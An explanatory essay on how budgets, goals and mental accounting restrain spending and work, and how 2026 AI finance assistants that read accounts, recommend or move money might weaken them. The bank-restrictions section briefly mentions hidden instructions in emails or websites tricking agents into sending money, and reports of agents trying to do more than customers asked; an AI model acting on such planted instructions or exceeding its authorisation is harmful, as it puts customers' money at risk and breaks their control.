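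They raise the same concern about a European rule that requires brokers and advisers to notify clients when their portfolios have fallen 10 percent since the start of the quarter. Clients can ignore the notice, but knowing that it will come may encourage them to buy riskier assets. Similarly, an assistant that only messaged the man when he had lost $100 might make him feel safer without making him any more likely to go home.

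A delay can make a limit firmer without making it permanent. The Gambling Commission's technical standards for online gambling in Great Britain require companies to lower a customer's limit promptly, but to raise it only after she has waited 24 hours and then confirmed that she still wants the increase. Since October 2025, companies have also had to prompt new customers to set a financial limit before their first deposit. The prompt will probably lead more people to set limits, but the experiments suggest it could also reassure some people who would otherwise not have deposited money.

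The difference in timing makes sense if people mostly ask for higher limits when they are chasing losses. A man who has just lost $100 has to wait until the next day, when he may no longer want to win it back. A man who wants a larger stake for a holiday in Las Vegas can ask a day early, so the delay hardly affects him. A lower limit can take effect at once because people don't need protection from a sudden wish to gamble less.

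A limit with one company can't stop a customer from opening an account with another. An assistant that sees all the man's accounts could apply a single limit to all his gambling and make him wait a day before raising it. Its complete view of his money would then help it keep his stake separate. But if he can switch off the assistant and pay with his phone, the limit is no firmer than the ones that four out of five people overrode, and his trust in the limit may be the reason he went to the casino.

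## Daily goals against weekly goals

A personal goal is even less binding than a gambling limit that people can override, because missing it carries no penalty. Suppose a freelance translator plans to work six hours on Monday and six on Tuesday. On Monday afternoon she asks her AI assistant whether she can stop early. The assistant tracks her hours by the week, so it tells her that she can make up the time tomorrow. That's true, but she might have kept working if the assistant hadn't said it.

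Koch and Nafziger developed a theory of when people do better with separate goals and when they do better with a combined one. They then ran an experiment in which some people set daily goals and others set a weekly one. The experiment concerns work rather than spending, but it is the closest experimental test of what happens when someone else combines a person's separate goals or budgets into a broader one.

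### Why a goal can work without enforcement

In *Goals and bracketing under mental accounting* (Koch and Nafziger, 2016), a goal works by changing what a person expects. If the translator plans to work six hours, she comes to expect what six hours will bring her. If she then works only five, she feels the difference as a loss. If she is loss-averse, the prospect of that loss can offset her present bias. But she has to set a goal she will actually meet, since otherwise she wouldn't expect to meet it.

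The simpler model in Koch and Nafziger's *Motivational Goal Bracketing* (2017) can show what happens over two days. Suppose each hour of work eventually brings the translator 6 units of satisfaction. Work gets steadily more tiring, so the effort of another hour would reduce her satisfaction by about 4 units after four hours and 6 units after six. When she plans ahead, she therefore wants to work six hours a day. But with β = 2/3, the later reward for each hour feels like only 4 units on the day, so without a goal she stops after four hours.

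Now suppose she sets a goal of six hours for each day, and each hour she falls short will bring her 6 units of disappointment. The disappointment also comes later, so it feels like 4. Until she reaches her goal, another hour is worth 4 + 4 = 8 units, so she works the full six hours. She could hold herself to any daily goal up to eight hours.

A single goal of 12 hours lets her put off work. On Monday she knows she will make up any missing time on Tuesday, because she won't want to miss the goal. Tomorrow's tiredness counts only two thirds as much to her as today's, so she works 4.8 hours on Monday and 7.2 on Tuesday.

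| Goal | Monday | Tuesday | Total | Planner's net satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 hours | 4.0 hours | 8.0 hours | 32.0 |
| Six hours each day | 6.0 hours | 6.0 hours | 12.0 hours | 36.0 |
| 12 hours over both days | 4.8 hours | 7.2 hours | 12.0 hours | 34.56 |
| 11.5 hours over both days | 4.6 hours | 6.9 hours | 11.5 hours | 34.62 |

If she foresees the long Tuesday, she does slightly better by lowering her goal to about 11.5 hours, as in the last row. The model therefore predicts that people with one broad goal will put work off and set lower goals.

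### When a broad goal is better

The two-day example leaves out luck. A translator knows roughly what six hours will produce, but a researcher can work hard all day and produce nothing. If she judges two uncertain tasks together, success in one can offset failure in the other, as wins can offset losses when Samuelson's colleague combines his bets. Koch and Nafziger show that, for this reason, a person with no self-control problem does at least as well with a broad goal as with narrow ones.

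The same insurance has a drawback for a present-biased person. If she neglects one task, a lucky result in the other may make up for it, so she has less to fear from slacking. The table applies their formulas to two tasks that are equally likely to succeed and bring nothing if they fail. In this version of the theory, a person compares her results with each result she might have expected, weighted by its probability.

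| Chance that each task succeeds | Average loss from bad luck, separate goals | Average loss from bad luck, joint goal | Chance that slacking on one task causes a loss, separate goals | Chance that slacking on one task causes a loss, joint goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9.0% of a success | 8.2% | 81% | 75% |
| 70% | 21.0% | 16.6% | 49% | 43% |
| 50% | 25.0% | 18.8% | 25% | 25% |

A joint goal provides little insurance and weakens her motivation when success is likely, but when the chance of success is 50 percent, it removes a quarter of the average loss without affecting her motivation. If her present bias is strong enough to keep her from her ideal joint goal, separate goals are better when the chance of success is above a cut-off somewhere over 50 percent, and a joint goal is better when it is below. Koch and Nafziger suggest daily goals for preparing lectures and longer ones for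 research. They also point out that diet programmes often set daily limits on food but recommend weighing only once a week, since a person's weight varies from day to day for reasons she can't control.

The insurance depends on her learning both results together. If she hears about a bad Monday before she starts work on Tuesday, a good Tuesday comes too late to keep her from feeling the loss. In *Motivational Goal Bracketing with Non-rational Goals* (2021), which allows people to set goals they won't meet, Koch and Nafziger conclude that separate goals are always better in this case. An assistant that reported every result as it arrived would therefore remove the main advantage of a weekly goal.

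Hsiaw, in a theory of goal bracketing published in 2018, puts more weight on when people judge themselves. In an earlier version, as Koch and Nafziger describe it, a person works on two projects in turn and is tempted to stop each too soon, before it has had a chance to produce a better result. With separate goals, she faces any disappointment over the first project as soon as she stops it. A joint goal postpones that disappointment until she has finished the second project, and she gives it less weight because it is further away. In Koch and Nafziger's own theory, a broad goal can weaken her motivation even without this delay.

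It also matters which activities a goal combines. Koch and Nafziger find that, when results are certain, combining two equally tempting activities does no harm. A dieter can count crisps and chocolate together, but if she counts crisps with ordinary meals, she may use a healthy lunch to excuse the crisps. By this reasoning, an assistant could safely merge a person's clothes and restaurant budgets, but not her restaurant budget and pension contributions. Galperti's theory is less reassuring about merging clothes and restaurants, because Ann can't tell in advance which will tempt her more.

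### Counting zeros for a week

Koch and Nafziger tested their predictions on students at Aarhus University in Denmark. The students could count the zeros in up to 1,000 small tables between Monday and Friday, earning half a krone per table. Completing all of them took two to three hours and paid 500 kroner (about $83), much more than students usually earned for that time. But the work was dull, and they could do it online whenever they liked.

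The week before, most students set goals that nobody enforced. The researchers randomly assigned some to set a goal for each day and others to set one for the whole week, and emailed them reminders every day. They later added several other groups.

| Group | Students | Average goal for the week | Average tables counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily goals | 78 | 789 | 690 |
| Weekly goal | 77 | 682 | 521 |
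| Daily goals, repeated a year later | 75 | 796 | 572 |
| Daily goals, reminders of the weekly total | 75 | 791 | 649 |
| Not asked for a goal | 71 | – | 581 |
| Daily goals, at least one table a day | 47 | 858 | 487 |
| Weekly goal, at least one table a day | 45 | 750 | 558 |

In the original comparison, students with daily goals aimed 16 percent higher and counted 32 percent more tables than students with weekly goals. The difference in tables was statistically significant. The difference in goals was significant only at the 10 percent level, and only after the researchers adjusted for sex and counting speed.

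The effect looked smaller when the daily-goal condition was repeated a year later. Those students counted only 10 percent more tables than the original weekly group, though they came from a different pool and were slower at the task. The two groups with daily goals averaged 632 tables, 21 percent more than the weekly group. The students who weren't asked for a goal did not differ significantly from those with daily or weekly goals. Some of them may have set goals privately, but the experiment provides no evidence that asking people for a weekly goal is better than not asking for a goal.

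Students with daily goals worked on more days, an average of 3.3 compared with 2.7, and counted more tables each time they logged in. The model also predicted that students with weekly goals would catch up towards the end of the week, but they didn't. On Friday they counted an average of 70 tables, while the original daily group counted 105. About half of the students missed their goals, unlike the translator in the example, who always makes up her missing hours.

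Daily goals added up to more than weekly goals, but they don't seem to have been more unrealistic. Students set daily goals with five sliders instead of one, so Koch and Nafziger checked whether the total was higher only because small overestimates accumulated. They compared the goals with the students' own estimates of how many tables they could count if they used all their free time. Goals exceeded that number for 23 percent of students with daily goals and 30 percent of those with a weekly goal.

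### Showing only the weekly total

The fourth group in the table most resembles someone with a pooling assistant. These students set daily goals, but the reminders and the work screen showed them only the total for the week. Koch and Nafziger compared them with other students from the same pool, whom they had randomly assigned to the repeated daily group.

Students who saw only the total started more slowly, counting 154 tables on Monday compared with 200 for those who saw daily goals. On Friday they counted more, 120 compared with 69. Over the week they counted slightly more tables, though the difference was not statistically significant. Hiding the daily goals therefore seems to have delayed the work without reducing it. In the original comparison, the weekly group probably did less mainly because it had set lower goals. Nafziger and Koch interpret the result the same way in a later version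 of the paper.

If spending works the same way, an assistant that hides weekly limits and shows a monthly total might lead people to spend earlier in the month without spending more overall. An assistant that asks people to set a monthly limit from the start might do more harm, because they could choose a looser one.

The result also bears on whether people can protect their own brackets. In the 2016 theory, a person who decides on Monday to start thinking by the week gains nothing, because she still feels the loss of falling short of her old Monday goal. But the students' daily goals predicted their daily work only when the reminders repeated those goals, not when the students saw the weekly total. An assistant may therefore be able to undo a person's brackets just by changing what it shows her.

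### A minimum of one table a day

The last two groups had to count at least one table every day or lose all their pay for the week. Counting a table took less than a minute, and Koch and Nafziger expected the rule to help students get started. Instead, 36 percent of students with daily goals and 33 percent of those with a weekly goal either counted nothing or broke the rule. Without the rule, about 4 percent of students in the corresponding groups counted nothing.

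With daily goals, the rule significantly cut the average from 690 tables to 487. With a weekly goal, the average rose from 521 to 558, which was not significant. Most of those who dropped out failed at the start of the week. Under the ordinary rules, a student who missed Monday's goal could begin on Tuesday, but under the new rule she had already lost her pay.

Among students with a weekly goal, those who kept to the rule counted 811 tables on average, compared with 542 for those who had no rule and did at least some work. Some of this difference probably comes from which students were compared, because the rule had removed late starters from the first group but not from the second.

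Koch and Nafziger suspect that some students resented being controlled. Students were more likely to drop out if they had said in an earlier survey that they wouldn't set goals when revising for an exam. An assistant that cancelled a month's savings bonus after one missed deposit could do similar harm. It would be safer to remind the person on the second day and let her continue.

### Taxi drivers who stop early on good days

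Taxi drivers are the best-known example of people who may set themselves daily goals. As Koch and Nafziger recount, Camerer, Babcock, Loewenstein and Thaler reported in 1997 that New York drivers worked fewer hours on days when they earned more per hour. The researchers proposed that drivers aim for a certain income each day and go home when they reach it.

Suppose a driver aims for $225 a day, and fares bring in $22.50 an hour on a slow day and $30 on a good one. He works 10 hours on the slow day and 7.5 on the good one, and earns $450 in all. If he swapped the hours, he would earn $468.75, or 4.2 percent more, for the same 17.5 hours. Alternatively, he could work 10 hours on the good day and only long enough on the slow one to reach the same $450, which would save him 50 minutes.

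Koch and Nafziger quote an objection from Read, Loewenstein and Rabin to this seemingly clear case for broader bracketing. With a weekly target, a driver might quit early on any given day and tell himself he would make up the money later in the week. Koch and Nafziger's own model supports the objection. Daily goals are best for a driver with β = 0.5, even though he works fewer hours on good days. On a good day he is already pushing himself as hard as he can, while on a slow day the thought of what he could have earned on a good one keeps him going.

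But it is doubtful that most drivers behave this way. *Is Tomorrow Another Day?*, by the economist Henry Farber, argued that one good day barely changes a driver's long-run income, so the hours he has already worked should affect when he quits for the day much more than the money he has made. Farber allowed that income could matter more if drivers discounted the future very heavily. Crawford and Meng later found that a model with daily reference points fitted Farber's data well. In a field experiment by Fehr and Götte, only the loss-averse workers behaved as if they had daily income goals.

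Farber (2014) returned to the question in *Why You Can't Find a Taxi in the Rain* with records of every trip in every New York taxi from 2009 to 2013. Drivers tended to work more when they could earn more, whether or not they had expected the increase. Some drivers may still set income targets, since a minority might not show up in the overall pattern, but it is hard to argue that drivers in general go home early on good days. The 1997 paper was fairly cautious. Decision Science News, in *Do NYC cab drivers quit too early when it rains?*, points out that the paper never claimed drivers earn more in the rain, though people often cite it for that.

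### If the driver thinks by the month

Suppose an assistant persuades the driver with the $225 target to think about his monthly income instead. He could earn 4.2 percent more by moving hours from slow days to good ones. But if he also cut his hours by more than 4 percent, or about 42 minutes over the two days, he would earn less than he did with his daily target. The students with a weekly goal counted 24 percent fewer tables than the original daily group and 9 percent fewer than the repeated daily group. A similar fall in the driver's hours would more than cancel his gain.

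Drivers might slacken less than the students did, since they depend on the money. A driver who earns less because he works less isn't necessarily worse off. The assistant has helped him if he had always wanted shorter days, but not if he had planned to work the full hours and kept putting them off.

The drivers in Farber's later data already tend to work longer when fares are good, so monthly thinking would help them little and could still weaken their discipline. For a driver who does stop at $225, the assistant could keep the daily goal but set it in hours instead of dollars. He could aim for 10 hours when fares are good and 7.5 when they are slow, and the assistant could tell him each morning which kind of day to expect. He would then earn the extra $18.75, and because the goal is still daily, he couldn't put the work off to a later day.

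He should probably choose those hours in advance. Kaiser, Koch and Nafziger found in *Self-set Goals are Effective Self-Regulation Tools Despite Goal Revision* that people set higher goals a few days before a task than at the start of it, and worked more as a result. If the assistant waited until he was in the cab to ask how long he wanted to drive, he would probably choose a shorter day.

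## Financial assistants in 2026 and what they are allowed to do

In the earlier examples, the translator's assistant only answers her questions, while the one on the roulette player's phone can pay for his next bet. Products that companies released or announced for 2026 differ in the same way, and what a product can do determines which kind of restraint it could weaken.

| What the assistant can do | Products | What it could weaken |
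|---|---|---|
| Read accounts | OpenAI's finance feature in ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude Personal Finance | The habit of not looking at the total |
| Recommend what to do with the money | Both of these, and Meta's Muse | The label on money set aside for a purpose |
| Pay or move money after the user confirms | Cash App's Moneybot, and Muse for purchases | The delay before the money is available |
| Move money automatically | JPMorgan Chase's Smart Cash, Rivo, and Cleo's Autopilot (planned) | The label and the delay together |

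### Assistants that can only read accounts

OpenAI released its finance feature to US Pro subscribers on 15 May 2026 and extended it to the cheaper Plus plan on 25 June. OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that users connect their accounts through Plaid, a company that links banks to outside apps. ChatGPT can then see their balances, transactions, investments and debts, but it can't change anything in the accounts.

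Anthropic began testing a similar feature with paying US subscribers in November. It can read up to two years of transactions but can't move or invest money, according to Engadget's *Now Claude can help with your finances too*. Both were still read-only when the Brazilian magazine Exame (2026) compared them on 26 November.

An assistant with a read-only financial feature may still be able to take actions through outside services that users connect to it. In May, a company called Era announced a connector for Claude that it said would let users turn financial goals into automated actions (*Era Becomes the First Personal Finance Connector in Anthropic's Claude Directory*, Financial IT, 2026).

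An assistant that can't move money can still weaken a budget by showing the user their total balance. When the woman with two $50 accounts checks the first one on the 12th, she sees that it is empty. If she instead opens a dashboard that shows $4,000 across all her accounts, dinner looks affordable, and she can make the transfer herself.

The same information can also help her keep to a budget. In *Claude can now analyze your spending with its new Personal Finance tool*, Malik gives the example of a user who asks where her money went that month. Claude adds up her spending across all her accounts and sorts it into categories such as rent, food and shopping. If she pays for restaurants with three different cards, this may be the first time she sees her total restaurant spending.

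Whether an assistant shows total spending or total wealth therefore matters. Showing total spending makes a small purchase look like part of a large expense, as happened when people considered five lottery tickets at once, while showing total wealth makes the same purchase look trivial. It is unclear how much harm showing total wealth does. In Koch and Nafziger's study, students who saw a weekly total in place of their daily goals started more slowly but did about as much work by Friday.

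### Advice that sets budgets

The announcement of ChatGPT's finance feature includes a sample answer to a user who earns $110,000 and wants to save a little more. The answer suggests monthly caps of $450 on dining and $300 on shopping, a $400 ceiling on transport, a weekly target for groceries, and a 24-hour wait before any purchase over $75. It also recommends automatically saving $500 each month before spending anything else. A pooling assistant would have no reason to give most of this advice.

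This is close to the combination of a savings floor and category budgets in Galperti's theory. In another sample answer, for a user who has not connected any accounts, ChatGPT suggests removing saved cards from shopping apps and moving savings to a separate account "before you see it". OpenAI chose these examples to advertise the product, so they show what the company wants ChatGPT to recommend, but ChatGPT may not always give such advice.

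The plan also projects larger savings than its own figures support. ChatGPT lists what the user spent between 1 February and 9 May (98 days). The table converts those amounts to monthly averages and compares the savings from each limit with those ChatGPT projects. The grocery figure is based on the middle of the suggested range, and the subscription figure is ChatGPT's own estimate.

| Category | Average monthly spending | Suggested monthly limit | Saving at that limit | Saving ChatGPT projects |
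|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dining and drinks | $503 | $450 | $53 | $200 |
| Shopping | $388 | $300 | $88 | $200 |
| Transport | $450 | $400 | $50 | $150 |
| Groceries and household | $667 | $597 | $70 | $125 |
| Subscriptions and bills | $130 | $100 | $30 | $30 |
| Total | $2,138 | $1,847 | $291 | $705 |

ChatGPT may have compared the limits with the user's most expensive months, since it mentions that shopping can reach $500 to $700. But the limits would save her only about $290 compared with her average month. If she automatically puts $500 into savings and spends up to every limit, she will need about $210 a month more than before. She may have that much to spare. If she doesn't, she could end up charging the difference to a credit card and building up expensive debt alongside her savings.

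Advice can also weaken the labels people put on their money. A woman who asks how to pay for a new laptop might have $3,000 in an account she thinks of as her car fund. An assistant that sees only the balance can't tell this money from spare cash. ChatGPT lets users describe their plans, such as saving to buy a car early next year, and stores them as "financial memories" for later conversations. This protects the car fund only if the user mentions it.

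### A confirmation is not a delay

Moneybot is a chatbot for Cash App, a payments app owned by the US company Block. Castanet's *Cash App's Moneybot might know your spending habits better than you do* describes a demonstration that Cash App gave before the chatbot's gradual release. When a customer opens Moneybot, it analyses her spending and makes suggestions before she asks a question. If she wants $1,000 for a holiday in six months, it can set up an automatic savings plan. It can also buy shares or bitcoin for her. She has to confirm each transaction, but often she can do so just by pressing a button or replying "yes" in the chat.

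Meta launched Muse, a general personal assistant, on 8 September 2026. Reports conflict on what it can do with money. *Unterschätzte Gefahr durch KI-Agenten*, published by the German cryptocurrency site BTC-ECHO, describes Muse as already moving savings to accounts that pay more. But *Plaid powers Meta's new AI agent, Muse* (McGuirk, 2026) describes a connection that shares balances, transactions, investment holdings and mortgage details, and mentions no transfers between banks.

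Some users seem to have gone further by giving Muse their bank passwords. The chief executive of the broker Charles Schwab said his firm was blocking attempts by unauthorised agents, including Muse, to move clients' money 10 to 20 times a week, according to National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026).

Muse can shop with any payment method a US customer has saved in Link, the digital wallet run by the payments company Stripe. The customer approves the total for each purchase in the chat. At shops that don't accept Link, Muse then receives a virtual card number that works once, for that purchase. Muse never has access to the customer's own payment details.

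These confirmations protect people from an assistant that buys the wrong thing or misunderstands an instruction. They do much less for someone who wants a purchase now and will regret it later. If an assistant asks the woman on the 12th whether to pay for dinner from her second account, it is asking the doer, who wants dinner now. She can type "yes" in a second, whereas an online gambler in Britain has to wait a day to raise her limit.

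A request to approve a total also doesn't show which budget the money comes from. A customer who approves $38 for a shirt sees the price, but not that she has already spent her clothing money for the month. If she used to keep a rough count herself and stopped because the assistant now handles her purchases, the budget could lapse without her deciding to drop it.

### Rules that people approve in advance

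The London company Cleo (2026) announced a service called Autopilot on 5 February, with a waiting list for US users. Cleo intends it to act within limits the user sets and to carry out decisions she has already approved. At launch, Autopilot mainly made recommendations, though it could already block payments to particular merchants. Cleo described carrying out the recommendations as the next step.

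An assistant with greater powers can sometimes restrain its user better. Suppose a woman asks Cleo on payday to block a clothes shop where she tends to overspend. She decides as a planner, before anything in the shop tempts her. If the assistant had to ask permission for everything, it would ask her at the checkout, when the doer is more likely to decide. Automatic action therefore favours the planner, provided the user sets the rules beforehand.

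The block still has to stay in place when she wants to remove it. If she can remove it from the same phone, it might work no better than the betting limits that most people overrode in Heimer and colleagues' experiment. She could also buy a similar shirt from another shop.

Other automatic tools move money that people aren't using. Jamie Dimon, JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, wrote in his annual shareholder letter that the bank would make it easier in 2026 to move money automatically between checking accounts and brokerage products that pay more. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Wake Up $1.6 Trillion in Sleepy Bank Deposits* reports that the bank calls this Smart Cash. PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* reports that JPMorgan was still building it in mid-October.

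Rivo, a San Francisco start-up, raised $3.1 million in August for a similar service that works with a customer's existing bank. The service moves idle balances into Treasury bills, which are short-term loans to the US government, and returns the money in time to pay the customer's bills.

These transfers could strengthen self-control by moving money from a more tempting account to a less tempting one, but the effect depends on what triggers a transfer back. If the tool returns money only for scheduled bills such as rent, the checking account can still run low after a week of restaurant meals, and the customer will notice. If it tops up the account whenever the balance falls, she can keep spending without seeing it empty.

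Some automatic actions don't interfere with self-control. Rowan, an agent from the budgeting company Rocket Money, cancels subscriptions that customers have forgotten about and negotiates their bills. A forgotten subscription doesn't help anyone limit their spending, so canceling it just saves the customer money.

### What idle cash could earn

The strongest financial argument for letting an assistant move money by itself is that many people keep cash where it earns almost nothing. On 27 September 2026, Torsten Sløk, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo Global Management, asked in a note whether AI agents could cause a new kind of bank run. US checking accounts pay an average of 0.1 percent a year, while he found alternatives paying 3.3 to 5 percent. Most people leave their cash where it is because comparing accounts and making transfers takes effort, and an agent could do both.

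Sløk warned that if every household used an agent to get the best return on its cash, banks could lose a large share of the cheap deposits that they lend out. Andrew Coombs, an analyst at Citi, expects a more gradual change, because trust and regulation will probably limit how much people use outside agents for banking.

A household with a balance of $5,000 earns $5 a year at 0.1 percent, $165 at 3.3 percent and $250 at 5 percent. Moving the money from the lowest rate to one of the higher two gains $160 to $245 a year before tax. If the money is already in an average savings account, which pays 0.4 percent according to BTC-ECHO, the gain is $145 to $230.

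Suppose the move makes the money easier to spend, and the household spends some of it on things its planner values at 60 cents on the dollar. Between $400 and $613 of such spending a year, or about $8 to $12 a week, would cancel the gain. If the planner saw no value in the spending, $3 to $5 a week would be enough.

Interest hardly matters for small budgets. The woman who sets aside $50 for the second half of the month could earn about 10 cents by keeping it at 5 percent for two weeks. In the two-period example, losing the division between her accounts left her planner worse off by the equivalent of $5.70. The argument about idle cash applies to thousands of dollars that sit untouched for months, but it is almost no reason for an assistant to merge someone's weekly spending money.

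People can earn more interest without merging their savings. Someone with $5,000 in a holiday fund could move it all to a separate account with a higher rate and earn as much on it as if the assistant had pooled it with her other money at that rate.

### Why the banks shut out outside agents

In October 2026, several of the largest US banks restricted agents that log in to customers' accounts. The table combines restrictions described by National Law Review and The Paypers' *Citi and BofA restrict AI agent access to accounts* (2026).

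| Institution | Rule for outside agents | What customers can still do |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | May not act inside customers' accounts | Share balances and other data through approved connections |
| Citigroup | May not log in or make transactions | Share limited data through certain providers |
| Charles Schwab | Blocks unauthorised agents | Schwab is building connections that share data but can't move money |
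| Bank of America | Limits access to deposits until it settles who is liable for payments | Share balances through approved connections |
| Wells Fargo | Allows agents at the customer's own risk, under terms effective 24 November | Use an agent, though the bank may end its access at any time |

The banks have good security reasons for these limits. An agent that uses a customer's password looks like the customer to the bank's computers and can do anything she can. A criminal could hide instructions in an email or on a website that trick the agent into sending money to the wrong person. Morgan Stanley also began blocking outside agents, though it had seen no rogue ones on its own systems. Some banks reported agents trying to do more than customers had asked, but Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts* notes that there were no confirmed reports of customers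 losing money as a result.

The banks also have a financial reason. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo together hold about $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest. The Paypers reports that paying 3 percent on those deposits would cost the three banks $47 billion a year, nearly half of their combined earnings.

The restrictions both help and hinder someone who relies on separate accounts. Because an outside agent can't move money out of her savings, she has to make the transfer herself. But she can usually do that in the bank's own app within seconds, which gives her little time to reconsider. The restrictions also prevent an outside agent from helping her, such as by moving money into savings on payday. A bank that shuts out other companies' agents may still build its own, as JPMorgan is doing.

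The new contracts may matter more to her if something goes wrong. Wells Fargo will treat any transaction an agent starts as authorised by the customer. From 1 January 2027, JPMorgan will treat instructions from any agent to which a customer gives access as the customer's own. If such an agent spent her holiday savings on a restaurant meal, the bank would treat that as her decision, even if she had set the money aside to stop herself spending it on restaurants.

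US law has not settled what access banks must allow. In October 2024, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a rule requiring banks to share account data with companies that a customer authorises. A federal court stopped the Bureau from enforcing it, and in August 2026 the Bureau sent a revised proposal to the White House budget office for review. The open questions include who can act as a customer's authorised representative and whether banks may charge for access.

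### What language models recommend

*AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on language models' financial advice. The researchers asked 1,000 US adults to write three messages to an AI adviser. In the first, participants described their finances. In the other two, they asked how much to spend or save over the coming year and how to invest. The researchers then simulated people who sent such messages to GPT-5.2 every year and followed its answers for life. A second model turned each answer into amounts to spend, save and invest.

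GPT-5.2's advice put unusual weight on future needs over present spending, as the planner does in the planner-doer model. Many of the real respondents had saved little, but almost everyone in the simulation had more than $10,000 by the age of 30. Today's models are therefore unlikely to generally encourage people to spend whatever they can afford, but they could still weaken a particular budget while urging people to save more overall.

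GPT-5.2 also relied on simple rules, such as saving a round number or withdrawing a fixed share of savings in retirement. When simulated people lost their jobs, it advised them to cut their spending sharply, even if they had enough savings to avoid it. A pooling assistant would have used more of the savings, since standard theory recommends keeping spending fairly steady. At least in this case, GPT-5.2's advice preserved too much of the savings.

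When Choukhmane and colleagues tried a more structured message that gave details of the person's finances and referred to planning over a lifetime, GPT-5.2 relied less on simple rules and kept spending steadier. An assistant may therefore behave more like a pooling assistant when a user asks for the best plan for all her money than when she asks how to stick to a budget.

Some differences in the advice came from the user's stated gender rather than from what they wanted. When the researchers added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" to otherwise identical messages, GPT-5.2 recommended that the men put more of their money into diversified share funds. This effect accounted for about a third of the gap between the advice given to men and to women, and the rest came from what they had written. The main results were similar with Gemini 3 Flash and with GPT-5.6 Terra, a newer model.

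The simulation has two limits that matter for budgets. It treated each year's conversation as new, so GPT-5.2 had no record of any purpose a person had assigned to their savings the year before. It also left out decisions about managing credit, so it does not show whether a model would tell people to repay credit card debt from their savings.

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, gave twelve models questions that psychologists had used to find biases in people. One pair can help show whether models themselves bracket narrowly. In the first question, a person imagines receiving $1,000 and chooses between gaining $500 for certain and an even chance of gaining $1,000. In the second, she imagines receiving $2,000 and chooses between losing $500 for certain and an even chance of losing $1,000. Once she adds the money she was given, both questions offer the same choice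 between $1,500 for certain and an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. Most people nevertheless take the sure amount in the first and gamble in the second, because they judge the gain or loss separately from the rest of their money.

On questions about preferences such as this one, larger and more advanced models tended to answer more like people. Claude 3 Opus gave human-like answers to four of the six, while the older Claude 2 gave them to only one. On questions about beliefs, such as judging probabilities, larger and more advanced models tended to answer less like people. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten correctly, while the older Gemini 1.0 Pro got only two right.

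Bini and colleagues also told the models to think like a rational investor who follows standard economic theory, which made their answers only modestly more rational. A company that gave its assistant this instruction might push it slightly towards pooling. But newer models have since replaced all those mentioned here, and a model's own choice between two gambles may not predict what it would advise a customer to do with her restaurant money.

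OpenAI has tested its newer models' advice more directly, using a benchmark it worked on with more than 50 finance professionals that combines the quality and accuracy of answers. GPT-5.5 Thinking, the default model in ChatGPT's finance feature, scored 79 out of 100, and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 82.5. These are the company's own results, and experts who grade an answer can't see whether the user keeps to the dining cap it recommends.

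None of these three tests tracked what people spent after receiving advice. To find out whether an assistant weakens budgets, researchers could give it to randomly chosen people and compare their bank records with those of people who had to wait for it. They would also need to ask everyone beforehand which limits they were trying to keep, because an overspent restaurant budget and a deliberate change of plan look the same in a bank record.

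## What an assistant can infer from a budget

Researchers who run a trial can ask people which limits they want to keep, but an assistant in everyday use must often rely mostly on what its customer does. Reward inference, also called inverse reinforcement learning, means estimating what a person wants from what she does, using a model of how her choices relate to her wants.

Suppose a woman has spent her $50 entertainment budget for the week and turns down a $50 theatre ticket, as many people did in Heath and Soll's experiment. She may have little interest in theatre. She may want to go but make a bracketing error, treating an empty budget as if it meant she couldn't afford the ticket. Or she may want to go but refuse because she set the limit deliberately and doesn't trust herself to stop at one exception.

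| Explanation | What the assistant would do | What happens if the explanation is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little interest in theatre | Stop suggesting plays | She misses plays she would enjoy, even in weeks when she has money left in the budget |
| Bracketing error | Point out that she can afford the ticket and offer to pay from other money | She loses a limit that was restraining her |
| Deliberate limit | Leave her other money alone and suggest a play next week | She keeps missing evenings that are worth more to her than the money |

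The simplest models lead to the first explanation because they assume that people choose what they want most, apart from random slips. If u is how much more the woman values the play than keeping her $50, she buys the ticket with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ). If she turns down nine tickets in ten, u must be about −2.2, so the assistant concludes that she would rather have the money. Another hundred refusals would make it more confident, because the model doesn't include the possibility that she is keeping to a budget.

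That mistake is fairly easy to fix. If she buys theatre tickets early in the week and stops when her entertainment money runs out, she probably likes theatre. It is much harder to tell whether her limit is an error or a deliberate choice, because both explanations predict the same purchases.

### Inferring preferences from people who give in to temptation

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built a model that allows for present bias. In their example, Alice, a naive agent, takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop on the way and goes in. Beth, a sophisticated agent with similar tastes, takes a longer route that avoids the shop and reaches the café.

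The model uses hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value. Like the beta-delta formula, this can make people abandon their plans. The program calculates how likely each of many possible people would be to take the observed route. These people differ in their tastes, impatience and foresight, in how randomly they act, and in what they believe about which places are open.

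The program infers from Alice's walk that she is either naive or acting very randomly. If she is naive, she must value the café more than the doughnuts, or she wouldn't have set off towards it. But the difference must be small enough that she gave in when she reached the doughnuts.

In another test, one person chose doughnuts twice and reached the café once, by Beth's detour. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the café. A model without present bias inferred a preference for doughnuts, since the person had chosen them more often. The results differed because of the detour, which makes little sense for someone who doesn't expect to be tempted. A budget can be the same kind of evidence if the person has to give something up to keep it.

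The evidence in this example is weak, since 0.59 is not much better than a coin toss. When Evans and colleagues showed the same three walks to 50 people, 54 percent thought the person preferred the café. Even a clear majority would have shown only that the program's inferences match people's, and people may be wrong about each other. Other participants often explained Beth's detour without mentioning temptation. Some thought she had been heading for a noodle shop and hadn't known it was closed. An assistant has to consider the same possibility with a budget, because its customer may not know how much she has in her other accounts.

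### Why more observations may not help

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed a more basic difficulty. A person's behaviour depends on what she wants and on how she turns her wants into decisions. If an assistant assumes nothing about how she decides, any set of wants can explain anything she does. The woman who refuses the ticket might want exactly what she chooses, might want nothing and act from habit, or might want the opposite of everything she chooses and always choose wrongly.

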